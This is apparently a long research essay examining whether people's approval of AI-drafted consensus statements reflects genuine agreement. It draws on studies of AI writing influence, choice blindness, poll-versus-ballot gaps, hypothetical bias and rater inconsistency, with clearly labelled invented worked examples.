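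*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four debated topics, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. People's attitudes, intentions and support for policies all moved toward the summary they saw. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. The arguments were the same in both places, so they can't be the whole explanation for the shift, unless more people read the summary when it was at the top. But position made no difference to intentions or policy support, and policy support is closer than attitudes to what people express when they rate a principle.

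### Preferring the AI's version of your own view

If drafts have this much influence because people haven't yet worked out what they think, asking them to write first should help. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK first rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each. An AI model then wrote its own paragraph from one of these inputs, and participants could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

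Participants made changes in only 23% of cases, and these were usually small. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own. In about half of those, or a third of all cases, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the writers of the AI versions as more confident and as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. Most participants had said they wouldn't want AI to make them seem more extreme. Telling a new group about this tendency didn't change how often they edited or how often they preferred the AI's version.

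People may have approved text that overstated their views because it was clear and well written, or the AI may have expressed a firm opinion that they had put badly. Readers see only the text, so their judgments can't show which happened. But another result from Röttger and colleagues is worrying either way. When they had the model write several paragraphs and chose the one whose stance was predicted to be closest to the person's own, exaggeration fell by more than half, but the share of cases in which people preferred the AI's paragraph also fell, from 59% to 49%. The chosen paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident, which may be why people liked them less. A system that picks the draft with the highest predicted approval would tend to favor text that overstates people's positions.

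Polished writing also seems to be more persuasive. In a study with 7,996 readers, AI paragraphs changed readers' opinions by 1.4 points more, out of 100, than human paragraphs did. The advantage was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and not significant where it had changed little. Confident prose may therefore explain some of the persuasion that seems to come from the reasons given.

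### Defending the opposite view

Choice-blindness experiments raise a more basic doubt about whether people have a settled view for a draft to distort. In these experiments, people make a choice, researchers secretly swap it for another, and many people accept the substitute as their own and explain why they chose it.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a Swedish park a questionnaire on a clipboard. Some rated general moral principles on a nine-point scale, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When people turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of those statements next to the ratings they had given. Someone who had agreed that the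 state should forbid such monitoring now appeared to have agreed that the state should permit it. The researchers then asked people to read out and explain some of their answers, including their answers to two reversed statements.

People failed to notice just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Three independent judges read transcripts of the explanations without seeing the ratings, and they unanimously judged 53% of the participants to have argued for the opposite of their original position at least once. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale, and those who said they held strong moral views noticed no more often than others.

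The effect has appeared elsewhere, though its size varies. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's answers on campaign issues before a Swedish general election, and participants noticed no more than 22% of the changes. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran an online version in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election, and participants left 55% of the reversals uncorrected. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback about their survey answers made Americans see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least temporarily.

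Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that people have no moral views and make up an answer when someone asks. By that standard, half the population would have no real attitude to any of the issues in the study, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen issues that Swedes were hearing about in the news.

We should also be careful because the altered sheet was the participant's own questionnaire, with their own marks on it, and the interviewer summed up each answer by saying "so you do agree that…". People usually have good reason to trust their own written records over their memory of a few minutes ago. Someone who does so here is mistaken about what they ticked, but they may still have had a view when they ticked it.

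Some people may also notice a problem and keep quiet. In Argentina, people were less confident in reversed answers than in genuine ones, even when they didn't ask to change them. Perhaps they sensed that something was wrong without knowing what, or they found it awkward to correct a survey, which would be a form of acquiescence.

The Argentine voters also mostly stuck with their candidates. After reversing the voters' answers, the researchers told them that their views were closer to the other candidate's. Only 5% changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9% in a group whose answers the researchers had not changed. None of the 56 people in a face-to-face version switched candidates. The online reversals were mild, placing answers just past the middle of the scale, but people can evidently have vague views on a dozen policies and still know whom they want to vote for.

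Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2021) prefer to say that people who defend a swapped answer have changed their choice without realising it, whereas the usual account is that they are wrong about what they chose. If Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett are right, the person defending government monitoring now favours it, so the rating and the explanation are both sincere, and the problem is how easily the view changed.

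Under either interpretation, the common practice of checking a rating by asking people to explain it is unreliable for AI-drafted statements, because someone can give a coherent explanation for a position they rejected five minutes earlier. How a system presents people's views back to them also matters, because a participant whose opinion the model has misrepresented may accept the model's report of the group's view as correct.

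### When people know that AI is involved

Knowing that AI is involved can also lower ratings. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked 1,850 people in Germany about public discussions in which either an AI system or a person did a task such as choosing topics, summarizing contributions or checking facts. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks, three of them assigned at random to AI.

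People were less willing to take part in a discussion when AI did the work than when humans did, and they expected the discussion to be of lower quality. Both differences were about 0.3 points, or 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for quality. The differences were clear for tasks such as summarizing contributions and combining opinions, which a system that drafts consensus statements also does. For fact-checking, people rated AI and humans about the same. Among respondents who saw AI as beneficial or low in risk, the differences were small or absent.

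Nobody in this study used an AI system or read a statement written by one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that this may be why their results differ from those of Tessler and colleagues, whose participants used an AI system and preferred its statements. They add that most people deciding whether to join such a discussion won't have used one either. People who dislike AI may therefore stay away, and a high approval rate among those who take part won't reflect the views of those who stayed away.

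This penalty and the pull of the draft could cancel out in the total and still mislead us about individuals. Suppose that 70 people out of 100 would accept a principle and 30 would reject it. A well-written draft leads ten of the 30 to tick "agree", and dislike of AI leads ten of the 70 to tick "disagree". Approval is still 70%, but a third of the people who ticked "disagree" have no objection to the principle, and a third of the people who do object are counted as agreeing.

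### A test with two drafts

The matched rival drafts described in the section on question wording can show how many people would endorse whichever draft they saw. If people also write down their own principle before seeing a draft, we can see whose answers the draft changed.

Suppose a hospital can't see all its patients promptly, and 900 people consider how it should order them. Each person first writes a principle in their own words. Assistants who don't know the rest of the design sort these principles and find that 40% put the patients who have waited longest first, 40% put those in most pain first, and 20% say something else. The researchers then randomly assign 300 people to see an AI draft favouring waiting time, 300 to see one favouring pain, and 300 to see no draft.

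| People who endorse the draft they saw | Waiting-time draft | Pain draft |
|---|---|---|
| Had written a waiting-time principle | 108 of 120 | 54 of 120 |
| Had written a pain principle | 60 of 120 | 108 of 120 |
| Had written something else | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| **All** | **210 of 300 (70%)** | **204 of 300 (68%)** |

The hospital can follow only one of the two policies, but 70% of people approved the waiting-time draft and nearly as many approved the draft for the opposite policy. A team that tested only one draft would have reported clear majority support for it. Approval here depends mostly on which draft people happened to see. If only 35% had endorsed the second draft, we could have been more confident that people were responding to the policy.

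To find out how many people the draft has won over, the researchers finish by asking all 900 which rule the hospital should use, with a one-sentence description of each. Among those who saw no draft, 50% choose waiting time. Among those who saw the waiting-time draft, 58% do. Assuming that everyone who chooses this rule also endorsed its draft, we can divide up the 70%:

50 (would choose it anyway) + 8 (moved by the draft) + 12 (endorse it but prefer the other rule) = 70

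An "agree" from the 12% is the least informative on its own, because these people may find the draft tolerable, or they may have been polite or gone along with the default. Describing the text to a random half of participants as "the current proposal" and to the other half as "one suggestion among several" would show how much the default matters. If 74% endorsed it under the first description and 66% under the second, calling it the current proposal would have raised endorsement by eight percentage points.

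The 8% changed their preference through anchoring or persuasion. Showing people a version of the draft that states the rule without reasons would help separate the two effects. If that version moved people by three points instead of eight, the reasons would account for the other five.

A real study would need more people, about 1,000 for each version, to measure an eight-point difference in approval to within four points.

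Writing first may also weaken the effect being tested, because people who have just written down a view may feel committed to it. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions beforehand for this reason. Collecting the principles a few weeks earlier, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did with opinions, reduces the problem. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments also wrote first, and groups ended up less divided. But no group was randomly given a well-written statement for the opposite policy, so we can't tell how far people would have followed it.

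### Surfacing statements instead of drafting them

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not having AI write the statement. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have written from AI that generates consensus statements. A system of the first kind might search thousands of comments and highlight those that people from opposing camps both support, so participants can see agreement they may not have known about. They argue that a system that generates a statement risks replacing the discussion that would have made the agreement worth having. Where AI does make suggestions, they recommend offering several options, because a single recommendation creates an anchor.

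The case for surfacing is good when the concern is AI-written prose. Ordinary comments don't come from a model trained to get high ratings, and each has an author who can explain what they meant. In the housing group, the fourth participant's objection to subsidies would have stayed on the list in the participant's own words, and the other four could have voted on it.

But a human-written sentence at the top of a page can also anchor people, and software still chooses that sentence. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt better represented, and thought the process fairer, when they read comments similar to their own views before different ones. The order of the comments caused this effect, not the comments themselves. Choosing comments that opposing camps both support may also favour vague ones, as choosing drafts for approval can.

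Surfacing has a drawback too, since the best compromise may be one that nobody has written. The people in the housing group who favoured subsidies each attached different conditions, and a model could combine these as no single comment did. The two-draft test could measure whether that is worth the extra influence of a polished draft. Researchers would run it once with AI drafts for the two hospital rules and once with the best participant comment for each. If both comments also won majorities, replacing the AI's prose with people's own words would not have solved the problem.

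## Approval compared with choices that bind

Agreeing with a statement in a survey doesn't commit people to anything, whether an AI or a person wrote it. They can tick "agree" on housing subsidies without paying the tax that would fund them. A principle that a government or company applies will burden someone, and people may feel differently about it then.

### Agreeing only to what you could honour

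In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which revived the idea of a social contract, John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He required them to choose in good faith, so they could agree only to principles they could honour even if things went badly for them. He called the difficulty of keeping such an agreement the "strains of commitment".

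Rawls used this idea against principles that aim at the highest total or average welfare. The economist John Harsanyi thought that rational people behind the veil of ignorance would choose such a principle because it offers each of them the best prospects. Rawls replied that some of them would lose the gamble and have to accept poor lives so that people already better off could have more. He doubted that anyone could sincerely promise to do that.

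For example, Rawls would want each resident of the island to ask, before approving the lottery for power cuts, whether they could keep to the result in February, after two months of cold evenings, while their neighbours' lights were on.

People who rate a principle on an agreement scale aren't promising to abide by it. Whether they could keep such a promise is also a separate question from whether they could reasonably reject the principle. But if support falls sharply once people have to give something up for the principle, that is a good reason to look for a burden that the ratings didn't reflect.

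### Earning money under a chosen principle

Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, ran the laboratory test closest to Rawls's concern. Groups of five students discussed how to distribute income before they knew what each of them would earn. They could choose to maximize the average income, or to maximize the lowest income, as Rawls proposed. They could also choose to maximize the average while limiting the gap between the top and the bottom, or while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The last option, which the researchers called a floor constraint, was by far the most popular.

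The students then worked for money, correcting spelling mistakes in difficult texts. After each of three rounds, the researchers taxed students who had earned more than the minimum and gave the money to those who had earned less. Students in 18 groups had chosen the principle themselves, while the researchers had imposed the guaranteed minimum on ten groups.

Support for the guaranteed minimum held up well. Of 105 people, 68 ranked it first before the work and 66 did so afterwards, as six dropped it and four switched to it. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tracked how satisfied 101 people were with the principle. Fifty-eight never changed their answer, four changed it and changed back, 21 ended up more satisfied and 18 less. The taxpayers ended up no less satisfied than the people who received their money.

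People can still approve of a principle once it starts to cost them money. This is the most encouraging evidence for relying on ratings, but the principle in this case protects everyone from the worst outcome, and Rawls thought people could live with a principle of that kind.

The students' work showed a difference between dissenters and supporters that the satisfaction scores didn't. Every group had at least one dissenter, a member who did not rank the group's principle first, even when the rules required a unanimous decision. At first, dissenters corrected about as many mistakes as everyone else (5.2 against 5.4). By the last round, they corrected 5.0, while those who agreed with the principle corrected 6.9. The difference was largest among people who received transfers, where dissenters corrected 2.7 mistakes and the others 4.9.

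Perhaps the dissenters worked less because they resented the principle, which Rawls would call a strain of commitment. But the researchers didn't assign people to disagree, and some dissenters were in groups that had no say. Having no say seems to have mattered in itself. Recipients in groups that chose their principle raised their output from 3.7 corrections to 5.4, while the output of recipients under an imposed principle fell slightly, from 3.2 to 3.1. People who rate a finished AI draft have usually had less say than students who argued about four principles and then picked one, so we shouldn't assume they will be as committed.

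The stakes were also low. Students could earn around $40 for a few hours' work, whereas Rawls was thinking about people's whole lives. Frohlich and Oppenheimer doubt that higher stakes would have changed much, because the students discussed the principles as rules for a society and took the task seriously. Still, students who disliked a tax had to put up with it only for an afternoon, which most people can do.

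### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) applied Rawls's idea to AI in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four, where some fields had plenty of trees and others had few. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields. Some participants chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which field they had, and others already knew. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human.

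After the harvest, the researchers moved each participant to a randomly chosen field and asked which principle they would want for another round. The interesting cases are the people whose first choice had brought them help and would now leave them without it. These are the shares who stuck with their principle in the second study:

| Original choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
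|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Even in the best case, a third of people gave up their principle once it stopped benefiting them. Among those who had chosen the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, about seven in ten gave it up. This fits Rawls's prediction that people would find it harder to keep to a principle that sacrifices the worst off.

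The contrast between 66% and 30% is harder to interpret, because the veil may have made people more committed to their choice or may have changed which people made it. Someone who knew they had a poor field and chose to help the worst off may just have been helping themselves, and we would expect that person to switch after moving to a good field. People behind the veil couldn't know which principle would help them. Under either explanation, an "agree" from someone who knows that a principle will benefit them is poor evidence that they would accept it if it didn't.

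The second choice was also hypothetical, so more people might have switched if a bonus had depended on it. In two of the studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people kept their principle. Participants in one of these knew that the other players were bots, and participants in the other saw the principles only as charts labelled A and B.

### Rules for other people's cars

In surveys about self-driving cars, people approved of a rule that they didn't want applied to themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans what such a car should do if it could avoid killing ten pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger. In one survey, 76% said that sacrificing the passenger would be more moral. People also liked the idea of others buying cars that minimized deaths, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected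 its passengers even if more people died.

Respondents also did not want the government to require self-driving cars to minimize deaths. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 if the government left the cars' behaviour unregulated, and 21 if it imposed this requirement. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that such a law could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of cars that are safer overall.

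Someone can consistently approve of the rule and still refuse to buy the car, just as people can want everybody to limit how much they fish without wanting to be the only one who does. That reasoning would support a law that binds everyone, but the participants were unenthusiastic about such a law too.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues later found, in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), that people's judgments depend on whose place they imagine themselves in. When the researchers drew attention to the position of either the passenger or the pedestrian, people were more inclined to sacrifice the other.

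All of these answers came from surveys, and nobody had to buy a car or get into one. Part of the gap between approving of a rule and accepting it therefore appears even without real stakes, when respondents imagine being someone who might lose. A team with an AI-drafted principle could easily test for this gap by randomly assigning raters to judge the principle from the positions of different people it affects. If approval fell from 90% to 40% among those who imagined losing out, the team would know where to look for objections.

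### Polls and ballots on the same question

Many American states let voters decide directly whether a proposal becomes law, so researchers can compare poll answers with votes. In 2016, Nevada voted on whether to require background checks for private gun sales. Polls implied 86% support in the state, the political analyst Jonathan Robinson told Grossmann (2022) in *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, but the measure got 50.4% of the vote.

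Between 2014 and 2016, four states held votes on background checks for guns or ammunition, and all four measures did much worse than national surveys would have predicted. The gap was largest in Nevada, according to The Trace (2022), a news site that covers gun violence. The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* reported that Maine's measure lost by 52% to 48%.

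Robinson and the political scientists Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared polls and votes for about 200 measures going back to 1958. They estimated opinion in each state with a statistical model that combines national polls with data on the state's population. The estimates had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 with the results, so polls are a fair guide to which measures will do better than others. But polls overstate support for popular measures, both liberal and conservative. Laws requiring a parent's consent before a minor has an abortion, for example, also got less support in votes than in polls.

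We would expect random error to cause a little of this, since the highest of 200 imperfect estimates will usually be too high. But it is not enough to explain a 35-point error, which has several other possible explanations.

**Turnout.** Polls usually sample all adults, and not all adults vote. Morris (2021), in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling*, points out that adults as a whole are a little more liberal than voters, which could explain why polls overstate support for gun control but not why they overstate support for popular conservative measures. The numbers in Nevada also rule it out as the main cause. Suppose that 86% of adults supported background checks and nobody changed their mind. Even if every single non-voter was a supporter, a yes vote of 50.4% would be possible only if no more than 28% of adults had voted:

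50.4 × 0.28 + 100 × 0.72 ≈ 86

Turnout in a presidential election, which is when Nevada held this vote, is far higher than that.

Support for a proposal can depend on its legal wording. A typical poll asked whether people supported background checks on all potential gun buyers, including at gun shows and in private sales. The Nevada ballot asked whether to amend chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes to prohibit certain transfers of firearms, "except in certain circumstances", unless a licensed dealer had checked the buyer. Mellman (2022), in *Polls vs. initiative results*, tested several versions that lawyers had written for a single measure and found that support varied by 25 points. He also describes polls in which around nine in ten people wanted labels on genetically modified food. Support was between 45% and 66% when pollsters used wording closer to a ballot's, and voters in Washington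 State rejected the labels.

Mellman was the pollster for one of the background check campaigns, so he has an interest in defending polls. But his figures suggest that the wording alone could explain much of the gap.

During a campaign, opponents of a ballot measure have months to find something wrong with it. In Nevada, they argued that people would become criminals by lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip. Mellman says this argument moved votes even though the measure specifically exempted such loans. In *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?*, Jarvis (2013) used surveys on California ballot measures from 1997 to 2010 to test the conventional wisdom that support falls during a campaign, and found it surprisingly accurate. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* found in survey experiments that arguments against a measure were more effective than arguments for it, apparently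 because people give more weight to negative information.

A poll question about background checks doesn't remind people that they would be changing the law. *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording* (2017) randomly varied the wording of five ballot questions about minority rights and found that reluctance to change the law shifted the vote by 5 to 8 points, with the largest effect among the least informed. Robinson and his colleagues ran similar experiments on guns and parental consent. Telling people that a measure would change current law reduced support, mainly among those who were unsure or only weakly in favour. Robinson reports that this effect didn't explain the whole gap between polls and votes.

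Party loyalty probably also mattered. More than half of Nevada's voters were gun owners, Republicans or both, and opponents tried to make the vote an expression of identity. These explanations overlap, so we can't add up their effects to get 35 points. For example, a campaign can exploit confusing legal text and people's caution about change at the same time.

Polls and votes sometimes match. The Fulcrum reports that 86% of Maine voters backed a ban on foreign spending in the state's ballot campaigns, and that a nationwide survey had found 79% support for the idea. It adds that polls on abortion rights were in line with several recent votes. Robinson found the smallest gaps on issues where the public was closely divided. Perhaps people have already heard the arguments on those issues, so they learn less from a campaign.

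If so, support for AI-drafted consensus statements is likely to follow the pattern for background checks more than the one for abortion. Developers choose these statements because nearly everyone agrees with them, and raters have usually heard no one argue against them.

Neither a vote nor a poll is the correct measure of what people would accept. Someone who voted no because of the story about the niece had no good reason to reject the measure, since the story was false. But if the measure had lacked that exemption, the campaign would have revealed a real burden that supporters of "background checks on all sales" may never have considered.

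### Real money and real harm

Economists have studied the difference between what people say they would pay for something and what they do pay. They call it hypothetical bias. Its size depends heavily on which studies are included:

- List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average.
- James Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, kept only studies that had asked for real and hypothetical payments in the same way. The median overstatement was 35%, though a few studies had found enormous ones.
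- Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, looked at ordinary products and put the average at 21%.

By the middle estimate, someone who says they would give £13.50 to a flood defence fund would actually give about £10. The error is moderate, but an agreement scale is further from real payment than the questions in any of these studies, because it doesn't include a price. A person who agrees that "the town should invest in flood defences" might be willing to pay £100 a year or nothing.

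With moral choices, the gap can go in either direction. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave people money that they could keep or give up to spare someone electric shocks. People with real money were much more selfish than people given a hypothetical version said they would be themselves. When the researchers described the hypothetical situation in more detail, the answers moved closer to what people did with real money. So some of the gap came from a lack of detail, and a better question could reduce it.

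Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told students that five mice were about to get a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would direct it to one other mouse. Of the students who faced this choice with live mice in front of them, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined it said they would. (No mouse got a shock.) A rating of the principle "it is acceptable to harm one to spare five" might therefore have understated how many people would act on it, so we can't assume that approval always falls when the choice is real.

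The best-known case of surveys matching real decisions comes from Switzerland, where some towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet describing the applicants. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed similar descriptions to a sample of the same population and asked whom they would accept. In the most accurate version of the survey, which showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of origin, education and other characteristics were within two percentage points of the real effects, on average.

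This counts against the idea that survey answers have no bearing on real votes. But the survey reproduced the differences in support between applicants, whereas an approval rate measures the level of support. Suppose that 70% of survey respondents would accept an applicant from Italy and 50% would accept one from Turkey, while the real votes were 55% and 35%. The survey would have measured the 20-point effect of origin correctly but overstated support for both applicants by 15 points. The Swiss result is therefore a reason to trust survey comparisons between two AI-drafted statements more than the approval rate of either.

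The conditions in Switzerland were also unusually favourable. Respondents read almost the same information as the voters and answered almost the same question. Neither group lost anything if an applicant succeeded, and the applicants, who had the most to lose, couldn't vote.

### Accepting a decision you voted against

People can accept a decision as legitimate even when it isn't the one they wanted, which political scientists call "losers' consent". Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, measured this in an experiment with 181 Americans. Participants voted on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and read that an AI model had generated them from interviews. The software then announced a decision on each proposal that always went against the participant's vote.

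Before hearing the decisions, about half of the participants explored a display of other people's positions, where they could listen to recordings of those people describing their lives and work. Among participants who hadn't also given an interview of their own, the display raised trust in the legitimacy of the votes by about one and a half points on a seven-point scale. But their agreement that they would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with changed by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. A broader five-question measure of willingness to comply rose modestly, but the increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

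A tool can evidently increase people's trust in a decision much more than their readiness to live with it. Even their answers about complying had no consequences, since the decisions were simulated and nobody's wage changed.

In follow-up interviews, one participant said they would have to honour and respect a decision that went against them, but could still protest and write letters. That person would count as a consenting loser, and might also have excellent grounds for objecting to the policy. Another said they felt heard when a proposal passed, but wouldn't if it failed. That second comment is a reason to be cautious about the fairness ratings from the Habermas Machine experiments, where most people ended up with a statement they liked. To learn whether people accept the process, researchers would need to look separately at those who disliked the result.

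### From a vague statement to a monthly bill

Support fell least when people knew what they were agreeing to and could tolerate the worst outcome, as with the guaranteed minimum income, or when they would pay nothing themselves, as in the Swiss votes. It fell most when the people who had approved had to bear the cost, or when a short, appealing question left out the details that a law has to include.

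The housing consensus statement from the experiment by Bakker and colleagues is vague. It doesn't specify the size of the subsidy or whose taxes would rise. It limits the help to people with jobs but leaves open what happens to a family that loses its income a month after buying a house. Each of the five participants could fill in the answers that suited them. We should expect their support for an actual law to be much lower than their ratings of the statement, though none of the studies shows by how much.

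Researchers can find out how large the gap is for a particular statement by making it more concrete in stages. Suppose that 100 households live in an apartment building with a failing lift, 20 of them on the ground floor. A language model reads their comments and drafts the statement "We believe that everyone should help to keep our building accessible." The households rate it. They then rate a specific proposal, that each household should pay £20 a month for two years towards a new lift. Finally, they vote on that proposal, and the result binds the whole building. These are invented results:

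| Households in favour | Ground floor (20) | Upper floors (80) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement as drafted | 18 | 76 | 94 |
| The proposal with its cost | 8 | 68 | 76 |
| The binding vote | 5 | 63 | 68 |

Support falls by 26 points, 18 of them once the question includes the price. A survey that stated the price would have revealed most of the drop without a vote. The total also doesn't show who changed their minds. Thirteen households on the ground floor and 13 on the upper floors withdrew their support, but that is nearly three-quarters of the ground-floor households that had endorsed the statement and only about a sixth of the upper-floor households that had.

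For most of the 15 ground-floor households that voted no, £20 a month is probably a small burden compared with that of a neighbour in a wheelchair stuck on the fourth floor. It would be a heavier burden for a pensioner who cast the same vote but would have to turn off the heating to pay, and who could point out that the building might charge less to households that never use the lift.

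## Endorsement measured again after time or reflection

The residents of the apartment building changed their answers once the question included a price, but people also change their answers when the question stays the same. An endorsement that someone would withdraw next week is weak evidence that they wouldn't reject the statement.

### Two ratings in one session

In the consensus experiments by Bakker and colleagues, participants rated a round's statements one at a time in random order, then rated them all again in a new order only minutes later. Their own written opinion was on the screen both times, which should have made it easier to be consistent.

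The researchers scored each person's consistency with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts a move from "agree" to "disagree" as a bigger inconsistency than a move from "agree" to "strongly agree":

κ = 1 − (average difference between the two ratings) / (average difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing each of a person's first ratings with every one of their second ratings. Here are two invented participants, with only four statements each to keep the arithmetic short:

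| | First ratings | Second ratings | Average difference | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 2, 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 6 | 0.5 | 1.875 | 0.73 |
| Participant B | 5, 6, 6, 5 | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both people changed their ratings by one point on two of the four statements. A cut-off of 0.6 keeps A in the data but excludes B, even though B endorsed every statement both times. For the same amount of change, kappa is lower when a person rates all the statements similarly, so someone who mildly agrees with all of them can get the same score as someone who clicks at random.

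After the cut-off, 67% of people remained in the training data (1,028 of 1,524) and 69% in the evaluation data. Bakker and colleagues treated a low kappa as a sign that the person wasn't paying attention. They had some reason to, because the scores in their early data formed two clusters, divided at about 0.6, as we would expect if some people were trying and others were clicking through. But a careful reader with no settled view may also answer differently the second time.

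Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found this kind of inconsistency in the ratings of chatbot responses that developers use to train models. It persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and traits such as demographics and ideology hardly predicted it. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed the first rater's scores to having no preference, and the second's to a preference made up on the spot. But they inferred this mostly from the content of each exchange, so we don't know what the raters were thinking.

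Excluding inconsistent raters could raise or lower an approval rate. Suppose that 80% of the remaining raters, who make up 69% of the sample, approve of a statement. If 60% of the dropped raters approved, the rate for the whole sample would be 74%, and if 90% of them approved, it would be 83%. In one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the more consistent half of the raters judged requests to a chatbot to be 13 points more harmful, out of 100, than the less consistent half did. Dropping the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests.

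Excluding unreliable raters can also make unanimity easier to reach. If each person has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five members of a group will agree 33% of the time. If researchers exclude two of them as unreliable, the remaining three will all agree 51% of the time. Someone who clicked carelessly through a statement about housing may still be the person the policy would burden most. Researchers who exclude people for inconsistency should therefore report the approval rate with and without them.

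### The same percentage from different people

An approval rate can stay the same while the people behind it change. Suppose 100 people rate a statement in March and again in April, and 80 endorse it each time:

| | Endorse in April | Don't endorse in April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse in March | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Don't endorse in March | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | **80** | **20** | **100** |

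Only 70 people endorsed the statement both times. The other 30 failed to endorse it at least once, compared with 20 in each survey alone. Both surveys would also have found 80 endorsements if the same 80 people had endorsed it twice, or if only 60 people had done so. Researchers have to follow individuals to distinguish these cases, because two separate samples would show 80% both times in all of them.

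### Why answers change

Political scientists have argued about such tables since the 1960s. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's first answers poorly predicted their later ones. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion and answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes".

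Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were mostly at fault. Someone whose opinion hasn't changed may still interpret a vague question differently each time or hesitate between two answers. After allowing for this noise, Achen estimated that people's underlying opinions were quite stable.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argued that most people have mixed feelings about most political issues, rather than a single opinion per question, and answer from whatever considerations come to mind at the time. They used a survey in which interviewers asked people what was on their minds as they answered, then repeated the questions about a month later. On this account, a person might support housing subsidies on Monday while thinking of struggling young families, then oppose them on Thursday after opening a tax bill.

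All three explanations can produce exactly the table above:

| Explanation | Who the 100 people could be | Would endorse on three occasions out of three |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion (Converse) | 60 who agree and 40 who answer as if tossing a coin | 65 |
| Noisy question (Achen) | 89 who agree and 11 who disagree, each with an 11% chance of ticking the wrong side | 62 |
| Mixed considerations (Zaller and Feldman) | 80 who endorse it 92% of the time and 20 who endorse it 31% of the time | 63 |

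True support is 60% in the first row and 89% in the second. The third row has no single true figure, since 80% is just an average of people's leanings. A third survey would do little to distinguish the three rows, because their predictions in the last column are so close.

Dissent also means something different under each explanation. If Converse is right, none of the 20 people who declined to endorse the statement in March had an opinion against it. If Achen is right, about half of them did, and the rest ticked the wrong box. If Zaller and Feldman are right, each of them probably had a real consideration in mind, and may still have it on a day when they tick "agree". The third explanation matters most for finding reasonable objections, because it would mean that some people who endorse a statement could also say what is wrong with it.

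An AI draft lists several considerations, which affects what comes to mind when people rate it. Someone who rates the same draft a month later reads the same list again, so their rating may be more stable than their view of the policy.

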